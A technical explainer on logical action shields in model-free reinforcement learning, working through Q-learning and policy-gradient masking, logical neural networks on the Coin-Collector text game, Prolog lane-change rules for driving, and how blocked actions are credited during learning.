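# Logical rules as action shields in model-free reinforcement learning

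## Reinforcement learning, action sets and logical rules

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) change in response, and a number called the reward measures how good the step was. Over many trials the agent learns to favour actions that bring more reward. It also wastes many trials on actions that cannot work or achieve nothing, and in a robot or a vehicle some trials do damage. An action shield is a component that removes such actions before the agent executes them. A logical shield identifies them with human-readable rules built from operators such as AND, NOT and IMPLIES.

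Action shields draw on work in games and in formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of programs. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) reports that the full list of actions in the strategy game Dota 2 has 1,837,080 entries. Many of them are impossible at any given moment. For example, a player without gold cannot buy an item. Designers of game-playing agents therefore hide the impossible moves from the learner. The word "shield" comes from formal methods, where researchers had attached small components to running systems to enforce safety rules. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted the idea to agents that learn.

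### States, rewards and returns

Reinforcement learning problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r(s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a maze, the state might be the agent's position and the actions the four compass directions. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π(a | s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s.

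A good policy has to look beyond the next reward. Its target is the return, the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Discounting therefore gives an agent a mild incentive to reach rewards sooner.

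The agent normally does not know P. It can first learn a model of the environment and then plan with it, or it can go straight from experience to a policy or to estimates of how good each action is. The second way is model-free learning. It tends to have poor sample efficiency, meaning that the agent needs many interactions before it performs well, and this is the weakness that shields address. (A shield bolted onto a model-free learner may use a model of its own.)

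### Two kinds of model-free learner

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The bracket subtracts the old estimate from the new evidence (the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action), and the step size η sets how far the estimate moves. Murphy works through a corridor of three cells with a reward of 1 for stepping off the far end, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. All estimates start at zero. The first episode, one run from start to finish, gives the last step a value of 1. The second gives the step before it 0.9, and the third gives the first step 0.81. The reward's influence moves back only one cell per episode, so wandering makes learning slow.

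An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never discover a better one. An ε-greedy agent takes that action with probability 1 − ε and a random one with probability ε. With four directions and ε = 0.1, every direction has a probability of at least 0.025, so an agent that faces the same wall a thousand times will walk into it about 25 times, however low its estimate for that move. Designers can reduce ε during training, but it has to be fairly large early on, when the agent has the most to learn.

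Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. A neural network with parameters θ takes in the state and puts out one score l per action, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

π(aᵢ | s) = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

In an example by Huang and Ontañón, four actions with scores of 1.0 each get a probability of 0.25. The agent draws an action at random from this distribution. Once the episode is over, the simplest algorithm of the family, REINFORCE, changes the parameters by

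θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where Gₜ is the return from step t onwards and ∇ marks the direction in which a change of θ raises the quantity after it. Actions that preceded a high return become more likely. In the four-action example, a return of 1 after the first action pushes its score up by 0.75 times the step size and each of the other scores down by 0.25 times the step size. Softmax never gives an exact zero, so this learner too keeps some chance of every action, good or bad.

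### Rules as truth values

A proposition is a statement about the current state that is either true or false, such as "there is an exit to the west". Getting from raw input (text, pixels, sensor readings) to truth values is a problem in its own right, which the field calls grounding. Once the truth values are there, four operators combine them:

| A | B | NOT A | A AND B | A OR B | A IMPLIES B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
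| true | true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | true | false | false | true |

Only the last column tends to puzzle newcomers. An implication can be broken only when its left side is true, just as nobody can break the rule "if it rains, carry an umbrella" on a dry day. A IMPLIES B has the same truth values as (NOT A) OR B. Some operators can be defined from others. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026), for instance, starts from NOT and AND and defines A OR B as NOT (NOT A AND NOT B). Its language also has operators for time, which rules about the future require.

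### A maze with one rule

Kimura and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge by using Logical Neural Networks*, wrote rules of this kind for Coin-Collector, a text game in which the agent walks from room to room looking for a coin. Cut down to its simplest form, the game is a maze with four directions, and two propositions are enough for a useful rule:

- EMPTY: the room to the east has no coin.
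- ALL: the agent has visited every room connected to this one.

The rule is (NOT ALL AND EMPTY) IMPLIES NOT go-east. It forbids the agent from going east into a room without a coin while any neighbouring room is unexplored.

Suppose the agent has just come from the east, found nothing there, and has not yet tried the exit to the north. EMPTY and NOT ALL are then both true, so the left side of the rule is true. The shield now tests each action against the rule. Going east makes "go-east" true and the right side false, so the rule fails, because an implication is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. Going north, south or west makes "go-east" false and the right side true, so the rule holds. With 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a blocked one, in the order north, east, south, west, the action mask is [1, 0, 1, 1]. If there are several rules, an action gets a 1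 only if every rule is true when the agent takes it.

Value-based and policy-based learners can both use the mask. A Q-learner chooses the direction with the highest estimated value among the three that remain, and draws its random moves from the same three. If a policy gives the four directions probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, the shield sets the second to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.6, which gives 0.33, 0, 0.5 and 0.17.

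Kimura and colleagues included the proposition ALL in the rule so that the agent can turn back at a dead end, where the only way out leads to a room it has already found empty. Without ALL, the rule would be "EMPTY IMPLIES NOT go-east", repeated for each direction. That sounds sensible, but it would trap the agent even in a toy maze.

### Invalid, useless and unsafe actions

An action is invalid if the agent cannot carry it out, and useless if the agent can carry it out but makes no progress, as when it goes back to an empty room. Coin-Collector builds its commands from two verbs and five nouns, and the ten combinations include invalid ones such as "go coin". "Go north" is a proper command but fails in a room with no northern exit. In the version that *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic* (2021) describes, such commands carry no negative reward, so the agent gets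 little indication that they waste time. Agents waste more attempts as the action set grows. Huang and Ontañón trained agents in a small strategy game in which each command must first name a map cell containing one of the player's units, and usually only two cells qualify. A random pick succeeds one time in eight on a map of 4 × 4 cells, and about one time in 290 on a map of 24 × 24.

An unsafe action breaks a safety rule now or makes a later breach possible. Possible later breaches cause most of the difficulty. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to brake long before it reaches the edge, when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The present state is often enough to identify an invalid action, but identifying an unsafe one may require reasoning about everything that could follow.

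The same mechanism nevertheless works for all three, because the learner doesn't need the reason for a zero in the mask. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) defines its safety check as a function that takes a state and an action and returns 1 or 0, and a function of this form can also encode rules unrelated to safety. A shield against harm has to err on the side of blocking, so the paper's check may reject a safe action but must never pass an unsafe one. A filter for useless actions should instead err on the side of allowing them, since missing one wastes a few steps, while wrongly blocking an action can put the goal out of reach.

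### Blocking, penalties and cost limits

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an overview in Communications of the ACM, divides research on safe reinforcement learning into three categories: changing the reward, adding a second cost function, and blocking actions as the agent runs. The practical difference between them is what the agent may do while it is still learning.

Suppose reaching the goal of a maze gives a reward of 1, with γ = 0.99. The short route takes 15 steps, the first of which crosses a forbidden cell, and has a return of 0.860. The permitted route takes 17 steps and has a return of 0.843.

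With a penalty, the designer subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the agent enters the cell. A penalty of 0.01 leaves the short route worth 0.850, so the best policy still breaks the rule. A penalty above about 0.017 makes the best policy obey it, but in a realistic task nobody knows that threshold beforehand. Too large a penalty can also do harm. In one of Huang and Ontañón's tests, agents under the heaviest penalty ended up receiving no reward. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the agent learns to avoid the cell only after entering it, and ε-greedy exploration keeps sending it back. Krasowski and colleagues add that a hand-written reward may overlook details which the agent then exploits, and that a policy trained on a correct reward can still fail in situations it did not meet in training.

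The second approach keeps reward and harm in separate accounts. In a constrained Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, treat as the standard formulation, each action also has a cost c(s, a), and the agent maximises its return subject to

E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The E stands for an average over many runs. Suppose each entry into the forbidden cell counts as 1 toward the limit d, which is set to 0.1. The best policy that meets the limit takes the forbidden route in one run out of ten. The method is working correctly, but the formula limits how often the agent enters the cell on average rather than forbidding entry altogether.

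Lagrangian methods solve such problems by turning the cost into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ. The agent learns on the reward r − λc, and after each round of learning the algorithm updates the weight by λ ← λ + α(C − d), where C is the average cost under the current policy and α is a step size. Suppose that in the maze λ starts at 0, α is 0.01, and the agent finds the best policy for the current weight in every round. The agent first takes the forbidden route, so C is 1 and λ rises to 0.009. The forbidden route is still better, so the agent takes it again and λ rises to 0.018. Now the permitted route is better, so C drops to 0 and λ falls by 0.001 a round until the forbidden route is better again. From then on the agent breaks the rule in one round out of ten. A limit of d = 0 would exclude violations from the final policy, but λ would still rise only after the agent had incurred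 a cost. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues say that Lagrangian methods often work well in practice but cannot guarantee safety at any given time.

A shield puts a zero in the mask for that first step, so the agent never takes it, even in the first episode. Alshiekh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shield. A preemptive shield gives the agent the permitted actions before it chooses, as in the maze with the coin, and a post-posed shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it isn't permitted. Krasowski and colleagues further divide shields that replace actions by whether the substitute is any permitted action or the permitted action closest to the agent's choice.

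Their survey also ranks methods by how strongly they guarantee safety. Penalties and cost limits are soft constraints, so the agent may try every action and reach every state during training. Methods with probabilistic guarantees restrict the agent by estimated risk and occasionally allow an unsafe action. Methods with hard guarantees allow only actions that have passed a check, from the first step of training.

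Hard guarantees require knowledge in advance. Under a soft constraint, the agent can learn about danger from experience without a model of the environment, which Krasowski and colleagues consider the main advantage of such methods where mistakes do little harm. A shield needs someone to supply the rule, and also a model if the rule concerns the future. It also relies on its propositions being true. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield that keeps the agent out of every state marked "collision" still depends on the vision system to recognise the obstacle.

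## Rules that block actions from facts about the present state

At each step, the simplest shield turns the observation into true or false propositions, evaluates its rules using only those propositions, and allows every action that breaks no rule. It makes no forecast. In Coin-Collector, the observation is a short text, and a parser sets the proposition "found west room" to true when it finds the sentence "There is an unguarded exit to the west".

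The text omits some of the facts the shield needs. A room description does not mention where the agent has been, so the program keeps its own list of visited rooms and looks up "visited west room" there. A shield of this kind treats such records as part of the present state.

If every proposition is either true or false, a few lines of ordinary code can produce the mask. In *Reinforcement Learning with External Knowledge by using Logical Neural Networks*, Kimura and colleagues instead use a logical neural network, whose neurons compute AND, OR, NOT and IMPLIES. They argue that earlier methods required people to set every rule by hand, while the rules in such a network can also be trained on data. The shield relies on another property of these networks, their ability to detect when two pieces of information conflict.

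### Logical neural networks

Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, give every proposition its own neuron, and every operator in every formula another. Each neuron puts out two numbers between 0 and 1, a lower and an upper bound on how true its proposition or formula is. The pair can be in one of four states:

| State | Lower bound | Upper bound | Clearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
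| True | near 1 | near 1 | [1, 1] |
| False | near 0 | near 0 | [0, 0] |
| Unknown | near 0 | near 1 | [0, 1] |
| Contradiction | above the upper bound | below the lower bound | [1, 0] |

The designer sets what counts as near by picking a threshold between ½ and 1. Because facts can be unknown, the designer doesn't have to settle every one in advance. An agent that has not looked behind a door can leave "coin in the east room" at [0, 1], whereas many logic systems treat any statement missing from their knowledge base as false.

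The operators are ordinary arithmetic. In the version that Riegel and colleagues write out in most detail, they are

NOT x = 1 − x

x AND y = f(β − w₁(1 − x) − w₂(1 − y))

x OR y = f(1 − β + w₁x + w₂y)

x IMPLIES y = f(1 − β + w₁(1 − x) + w₂y)

where f cuts off anything below 0 or above 1. The weights w and the number β are open to training. With all of them at 1, x AND y comes to x + y − 1, or to 0 if that is negative. For inputs of 0 and 1 this reproduces the usual truth table, and for inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 it gives 0.7. Halving the weight of the second input raises the result to 0.8, because the 0.2 by which that input falls short of full truth now counts half.

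Inference runs through the formulas in both directions. An upward pass computes the bounds of a formula from the bounds of its parts, as in a truth table. A downward pass goes from the formula back to its parts. For example, if "x IMPLIES y" and x are both true, then y must be true, so the network raises the lower bound of y. When the weights and β are 1, the new lower bound of y is the lower bound of x plus the lower bound of the implication, minus 1.

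A neuron keeps the highest lower bound and the lowest upper bound it has received from any formula, so its bounds can only tighten. Riegel and colleagues prove that the alternating passes converge in finite time. Keeping the tightest bounds also makes conflicts visible. If one formula raises a proposition's lower bound to 1 and another lowers its upper bound to 0, the bounds cross and the neuron ends up at [1, 0].

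Riegel and colleagues use these crossings to find faulty rules. Their training objective adds max(0, lower − upper) for every neuron, so training tends to weaken rules that contradict the facts. In one test, they added incorrect rules to a knowledge base about a university, and the network used the resulting contradictions to locate those rules and reduce their influence.

### From a contradiction to a rejected action

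Kimura and colleagues turn this around. They take the rules as given and use the contradiction to find faulty actions.

In the maze from the previous section, the agent has come from an empty room to the east and has not yet tried the exit to the north. The rule was (NOT ALL AND EMPTY) IMPLIES NOT go-east. The parser and the list of visited rooms set NOT ALL and EMPTY to [1, 1], so the upward pass gives their conjunction [1, 1] too. The rule is assumed to be true. In the downward pass, the lower bound of NOT go-east therefore becomes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which is the same as an upper bound of 0 for go-east.

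Meanwhile the learner has proposed going east. The shield enters this proposal into the network as if it were a fact and sets "go-east" to true, which raises its lower bound to 1. The bounds have crossed. The contradiction value of an action a in state s adds up such crossings:

ctrd(a, s) = Σₙ max(0, lowerₙ − upperₙ)

The sum runs over all neurons n connected to the action's neuron. Going east scores 1 − 0 = 1. Going north conflicts with nothing and scores 0.

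Intermediate values arise when the facts are uncertain. If the left side of the rule has a lower bound of only 0.7, the upper bound of "go-east" falls to 0.3 and the contradiction is 0.7. Whether the shield blocks the action depends on a threshold α. Kimura and colleagues set it to 1, so a single conflict blocks the action only when it is complete. This lenient setting suits useless actions, but a designer would want a much lower α for a rule against collisions.

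Several partial conflicts can also add up to a block. For example, two conflicts of 0.6 sum to 1.2, which is over the threshold. *Supplement to Chapter 10* (2023), an addition to a textbook on neuro-symbolic reasoning, restates the method with the largest conflict in place of the sum, so the same action would be allowed because its largest conflict is only 0.6. It also notes that the method could use any logic that puts intervals on truth values, such as probabilistic logic, instead of logical neural networks.

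After a rejection, the shield sends the action back and the learner proposes its next candidate for the same test. The shield is therefore post-posed, but it leaves the choice of a substitute to the learner. IBM's patent application for the method, *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Logical Neural Network* (2022), describes one way to retry, which is to set the rejected action's Q-value to zero and again take the action with the highest value. If the Q-values are 0.8 for east, 0.5 for north and 0.3 for the other two directions, and the shield rejects east, its value drops to 0 and the learner proposes north. A mask would lead to the same choice, but the loop saves some computation when the first candidate passes, because the network then tests only one action.

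Logical neural networks can keep training while the agent plays, which can help a shield but can also weaken its rules. Training reduces contradictions, and it can reduce the contradiction between a rule and a forbidden action by weakening the rule. To make the block last, a designer has to keep the shield's rules fixed, or at least keep the learner's rejected proposals out of the data used to train them.

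### Recommending actions as well

A shield of this kind removes bad options and has no opinion on the rest. Kimura and colleagues therefore also propose LNNs-Guide, which gives every action a score:

v(a, s) = (lower + upper)/2 − ctrd(a, s)

Here the bounds come from the rules alone, without a proposal from the learner. The guide needs rules in favour of an action, such as "found east room IMPLIES go east", as well as rules against it. An exit to an unexplored room gets bounds of [1, 1] and a score of 1. If the rules imply nothing about a direction, its bounds stay at [0, 1] and it scores 0.5. An exit to a room the agent has already found empty gets a lower bound of 1 from the rule in favour and an upper bound of 0 from the rule against, so its score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

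A softmax turns the scores into probabilities P(a | s). In the maze, if north is unexplored, east is explored and empty, and south and west are unknown, the probabilities are 0.41 for north, 0.25 each for south and west, and 0.09 for east. The learner draws its random action from P when it explores, and takes the action with the highest product P(a | s) · Q(s, a) when it exploits.

The guide doesn't block any action, since east still has a probability of 0.09. The scores of −0.5 and 1 differ by 1.5, so a recommended action is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as a contradicted one. Learned values can outweigh this preference. If the learner values east at 0.5, north at 0.1 and the other two directions at 0, multiplying these values by the guide's probabilities gives 0.046 for east and 0.041 for north, and the agent goes back into the empty room. This is harmless in a game, and even useful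 when the rules are wrong, because experience can then correct them, but it would make the guide worthless as a safety measure.

Rules in favour of an action also do little to exclude other actions. *LOA* (Kimura, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a web demonstration of the same game. A simple network with only rules of the form "if there is an exit to the north, go north" recommends the single exit in the first room. In the next room it recommends both the east and south doors, although the south door leads back to the room the player has just left. Adding a rule against revisiting rooms leaves "go east" as the only recommendation.

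Other systems use rules mainly as advice. In *SymDQN*, Amador and Gierasimczuk (2025) add logic modules to a deep Q-network, a Q-learner that estimates its values with a neural network, to guide its choice of actions. *Boosting deep Reinforcement Learning using pretraining with Logical Options* (2026) has rules for the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine that rescues divers and must surface for air. One rule recommends getting air when oxygen is low, at least one diver is on board and the submarine is not below an enemy. Other rules give control to a logical agent if oxygen is low, the submarine is full or a diver is in sight, and to a neural network if oxygen is high, no divers are visible and there is still room on board. Because the rules are readable, anyone can check them for gaps. Taken literally, they recommend nothing when oxygen is low, no diver is on board and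 no enemy is around, even though they put the logical agent in control then.

### The Coin-Collector experiment

In *Counting to Explore and Generalize in Text-based Games*, Yuan, Côté and colleagues (2018) designed Coin-Collector as a chain of rooms with the player at one end and the coin at the other. Easy games have only this chain. In medium games each room on the path also has one dead end attached to it, and in hard games it has two. The map has no loops. A game's level is the number of steps on the shortest route to the coin.

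Their learner LSTM-DQN++ serves as the baseline for the shield. It reads the description word by word with a recurrent neural network, estimates separate Q-values for the verbs and the nouns, and averages the two to score a command. The "++" denotes a bonus of 1 whenever the agent sees a room description for the first time in an episode. Without such a bonus, the agent may never find the coin. *Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) notes that plain deep Q-learning never solved the hard games. The baseline thus already rewards the agent for entering new rooms, and the shield also bans it from re-entering old ones.

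Kimura and colleagues fitted their network to nine rules. For each of the four directions, one rule bans going that way, like the ban on going east in the maze, and another favours going that way when there is an exit. The ninth rule is "found coin in the room IMPLIES take coin".

LNNs-Guide learned fastest by a wide margin, followed by the shield and then the baseline. The evidence is a set of reward curves for this one game, with bands showing the standard deviation. The speed-up is hard to quantify because the paper has no table of results and does not give the level or difficulty of the games.

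The order is plausible. None of the nine rules covers walls or meaningless commands such as "take north". In a room with one new and one explored exit, the shield removes only one of ten commands, which raises the chance that a random choice takes the new exit from 10% to 11%. The guide raises it to 16%, if its probabilities cover all ten commands and the rules leave the other eight undecided. That is still low, so most of the guide's advantage probably comes from the greedy steps. When the Q-values are positive and about equal, as they may be early in training, P determines which product is largest, and the agent takes the new exit every time. This fits the paper's explanation that the shield intervenes only when the learner proposes something contradictory, while the guide gives recommendations at every step.

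A more serious doubt is that the two agents with rules had more information than the baseline. Through their rules, they could use a list of visited rooms, while the baseline had only the current description and its own previous command. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra facts rather than from their use in rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with First-Order Logic*, a later paper by the same group, suggests that facts can matter a great deal. It compared LSTM-DQN++ with a plain neural network that had no rules but received 26 truth values as input, including which directions the agent had already visited. Both trained on 50 small games and then played unseen ones. On easy games, after 100 rounds of training, the network with the facts reached an average reward of 0.91 and LSTM-DQN++ reached 0.07. On hard games, after 2,000 rounds, the figures were 0.97 and 0.04.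 A fair test of the shield would need an unshielded agent that gets the same facts, and the 2021 experiment had none.

An agent does not strictly need a record of visited rooms in this game either. When Yuan and colleagues trained LSTM-DQN++ on 500 hard games, it solved unseen ones almost perfectly. Apart from turning back at dead ends, it always tried the exits in anticlockwise order, a strategy that requires no memory beyond the previous command and works on any map without loops. With a shield, the learner can avoid having to discover this strategy, but the shield's rule must suit the map. In Coin-Collector the dead ends are one room deep. If they were two rooms deep, an agent coming back from the far end would reach a middle room whose neighbours it had already visited. The ban would no longer apply there, and the agent could wander back and forth.

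### Three slips in the description of the method

The paper calls an action safe if its contradiction value is α or higher, and unsafe if it is lower. A shield programmed from this definition would block the wrong actions. With α = 1, it would reject every harmless action, since those score 0, and allow only actions in full conflict with the rules. The results section instead describes a shield that prohibits actions with high contradiction values, so the mistake is very likely one of wording.

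In the patent application, the detailed description and one of the dependent claims give the coherent version, in which contradiction values below the threshold count as safe. But the first and main claim calls an action safe when its contradiction value exceeds the threshold, and a later passage repeats the sentence from the paper. A US patent office action, reproduced in Prosecution Insights' *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Logical Neural Network* (2026), quotes an amended main claim with the same reversal. The examiner rejected the claims on other grounds, chiefly as an abstract idea. The examiner also found it unclear how the worked example would carry over to safety, since it is about not visiting the same room twice, which concerns usefulness.

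The paper also misstates the rule itself in one place. The list of rules forbids going east if the agent has NOT visited all connected rooms, but the results section omits the NOT. Without it, the rule would do nothing at a junction with unexplored exits, where it is needed, and would block the way out of a dead end. The version with NOT fits the purpose that Kimura and colleagues state. It also fits the rule their later system learned from data, under which the agent goes back the way it came only when it has visited all the rooms around it.

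The guide multiplies each Q-value by P, which favours the recommended action only if the Q-values are positive. Suppose every direction in the maze has a Q-value of −1. The products are then −0.41 for north, −0.25 for south and west, and −0.09 for east, so the highest product belongs to the one direction that the rules advise against. If all Q-values are zero, every product is zero and the advice has no effect on the greedy choice. The retry in the patent application can also fail when Q-values are negative. If east is worth −0.2, every other direction is worth −0.5, and the rules reject east, setting its value to zero makes it the best candidate again, and the loop never ends.

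The problem is hard to see in Coin-Collector because the only rewards are 1 for the coin and the bonus for new rooms. No true Q-value can be negative, although a neural network may still output negative estimates early in training. The problem would show up immediately in a game that subtracts a point for every step. It is easy to fix by adding a multiple of log P to the Q-value, which favours recommended actions whether the Q-value is positive or negative. In the retry loop, the rejected action can be given a value of minus infinity instead of zero.

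### Hand-written rules for changing lanes

Most of the feedback in driving is negative, and an agent can't safely learn about collisions by having them. In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using a Neuro-Symbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Sharifi, Yildirim and Fallah (2023) use hand-written rules to block some actions of a deep Q-network that decides when a car on a motorway changes lanes. The network chooses among three actions: keep the lane, move left or move right.

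The rules are written in Prolog, a logic programming language. At every step the program receives one fact per vehicle, giving its lane, position, size and speed. It divides the car's surroundings into eight sections (front, front left, left and so on) and works out whether each is busy or free. Moving left is safe if there is a lane to the left and the sections on that side are free, and the same rule applies to moving right. The rules always permit keeping the lane, so there is always at least one permitted action. Prolog lists all the actions it can prove safe, and the Q-network chooses from this list, both when it explores and when it exploits. This is a preemptive shield, and it never multiplies anything by a Q-value, so negative Q-values cause no problems.

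Unlike in Coin-Collector, where an action was permitted unless a rule forbade it, the car here may change lanes only if a rule proves the change safe, so a forgotten rule makes the car too cautious. But the program treats a section as free whenever it has no vehicle on record there, even if the radar has missed a car. A logical neural network could instead leave such a section at [0, 1], meaning unknown, and a cautious rule could then forbid the move.

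Keeping the lane is only safe if the car brakes in time, and more rules take care of that. On a free road the car goes to the speed limit. Behind a slower vehicle at distance D, it changes its speed at the rate

a = (v_front² − v²) / (2(D − C))

where v is its own speed and C a critical distance. At 30 metres per second, 90 metres behind a vehicle that does 25, and with C = 35 metres, the car slows down by 2.5 metres per second every second. If it kept to that rate, it would match the other vehicle's speed after 2 seconds, with about 85 metres still between them. Closer than C, it brakes hard enough to stop within the remaining distance. The unshielded agent in the comparison had the same speed control, so the two differed only in the filter on lane changes.

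Sharifi and colleagues trained both agents for 1,500 episodes on an 840-metre track with traffic from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways. The shielded agent's reward levelled off after 500 episodes, and the unshielded agent's after 970, with large swings. During training, the shielded agent received no penalties for collisions or for leaving the road, while the unshielded agent lost an average of 10.65 points per episode to collisions and 60.1 to leaving the road. Leaving the road ended the episode and carried a penalty of 20 to 100 points, depending on how far the car had travelled, so the unshielded agent must have left the road in at least 60% of episodes. The shielded agent avoided this almost by definition, because the rules do not allow a lane change where there is no lane.

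The tests are more informative about learning. Sharifi and colleagues switched the rules off and let both networks drive 50 episodes, first in the direction of travel they knew from training and then in the opposite one:

| | Trained without rules, familiar direction | Trained with rules, familiar direction | Trained without rules, opposite direction | Trained with rules, opposite direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
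| Collisions | 14 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Times off the road | 0 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Lane changes | 204 | 43 | 115 | 38 |
| Time steps to the end | 657 | 592 | 684 | 603 |

With the shield switched off, the network that had trained behind it drove better than the one that had trained without it. In the familiar direction it collided in 4% of the episodes, against 28% for the other network. It also changed lanes far less often and still arrived sooner. In the opposite direction the difference in collisions was small, but only the network trained without the rules kept leaving the road. Sharifi and colleagues credit this to the symbolic rules, which they say generalise easily to new surroundings. But the rules were switched off in these tests, so the result can only reflect what the network had learned or how the program described the traffic to it. The tests did not measure how the complete system performs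 in unfamiliar traffic with its rules active.

The recorded traffic is another limitation. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths and can't react to the agent's car, so some of them hit it from behind. Sharifi and colleagues regard most of their shielded agent's collisions as unavoidable for this reason. Recorded traffic makes the test harder than real driving in some ways and easier in others, since real drivers brake for a car that cuts in but also react unpredictably.

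Filters of this type are now common. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists them among the hard constraints on learned driving policies. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) applies one to trucks. It masks lane changes that would leave the road, and those for which the gap is too small to the vehicle ahead in the current lane or to the vehicles ahead and behind in the new lane. The gap to the vehicle ahead in the new lane must be large enough for the whole manoeuvre, so even this simple mask has to account for the next few seconds.

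*GuardAD* (2026) argues that static rules fail to capture how traffic develops. A section of road that is free now may not be free when a vehicle gets there. The paper therefore proposes a safety layer for driving systems built on multimodal language models. The layer treats safety as a logical state, updates that state from the recent history of the car and its surroundings, and revises the planned action accordingly.

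Unlike lane changes, steering and acceleration have no short list of options to mask, so *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) corrects the policy's command instead. Each active rule limits either acceleration or steering, and where rules set different limits, the strictest applies. The guard then executes the permitted command closest to the one the policy proposed. Because each limit applies to a single control, this means clipping acceleration and steering separately. For example, if the policy proposes accelerating at 1 m/s² with a slight left turn, and an obstacle rule requires braking at 2 m/s² or more, the car brakes at exactly 2 m/s² and keeps the turn.

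## How a blocked action enters the learning update

A model-free learner improves by pairing each action with its result, and a shield can break this pairing. When the driving guard in the previous section replaces the policy's proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² with braking at 2 m/s², the reward that follows comes from the braking. The learner can assign that reward to the proposed action, the executed action, or both, and it can also subtract a penalty for the intervention. This choice affects what the agent learns, but not safety while the shield is on. Some options leave the agent with a poor policy however long it trains.

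### Preemptive shields, post-posed shields and ranked lists

With a preemptive shield, the agent chooses only among permitted actions, so the action it proposes is always the one executed. This avoids most of the difficulty of learning from blocked actions. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to learning in a new Markov decision process with the unsafe actions removed from each state. The learner must still handle a set of available actions that changes from state to state.

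A post-posed shield corrects the action after the agent has chosen it, and the learner needs no information about the shield. Engineers can even attach one to a policy that no longer learns. But the agent does not choose the substitute action, which may be a poor one for the task.

Alshiekh and colleagues let the agent influence which action replaces a blocked one by submitting a ranked list. Suppose an agent in a maze ranks east first, then south, then north. If the shield blocks east and south, the agent goes north. The shield chooses west itself only if all three are unsafe. When the list contains every action, the result is the same as masking the unsafe actions and taking the highest-ranked one left. Longer lists also allow more updates per step. If the shield rejects all three candidates, the agent can update four values, one for each rejected action and one for the action it executed.

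### Punishing or crediting the rejected action

In this scheme, the learner always updates the executed action with the reward it received. Alshiekh and colleagues allow the rejected action to be updated with either a punishment or the replacement's reward. Suppose the agent proposes east and the shield sends it north. The move earns a reward of 0 and leads to a room whose best action is worth 2. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the target for north is 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The target for east is also 1.8 if the learner gives it the same reward, or −1 + 1.8 = 0.8 if the learner punishes it with a reward of −1.

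Crediting gives east and north the same value, which is correct while the shield is on because choosing east has the same effect as choosing north. Penalizing east teaches the agent to prefer north without executing the unsafe move. The size of the penalty matters much less than in the unshielded maze, where too small a penalty left the forbidden route attractive. With the shield, the agent can always avoid the penalty by choosing the substitute itself, so in a fully observed problem with few actions, any penalty leaves the best policy unchanged.

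Krasowski and colleagues sort the possible records into four types:

| Record | Action the learner updates | Reward it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposed | as received |
| Adaption penalty | proposed | as received, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | executed | as received |
| Both | proposed and executed | minus a penalty for the proposed action, as received for the executed one |

One study compared four ways of including a blocked action in the learning update. It used a simulated quadrotor that had to hold its position, with five learning algorithms and ten runs of each. One of the four, the adaption penalty, lowers the reward whenever the shield changes an action. On average it gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, whether the shield replaced unsafe actions at random or moved them to the nearest safe one. Recording the executed action instead of the one the agent chose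 helped when the shield used the nearest safe action, but it made learning worse when the replacement was random.

Penalties did not help in one of the grid worlds that Alshiekh and colleagues tested, where a robot had to visit two regions in order while an opponent circled between them. Only the agent that listed three candidate actions and received no penalties found the optimal path. Agents that listed one action, or that were penalized, settled on worse paths. The paper does not explain why. One possible explanation is that the learner's table left out the opponent's position. The same move would then be safe at some times and unsafe at others, and a few penalties could teach the agent to avoid a move that is usually safe.

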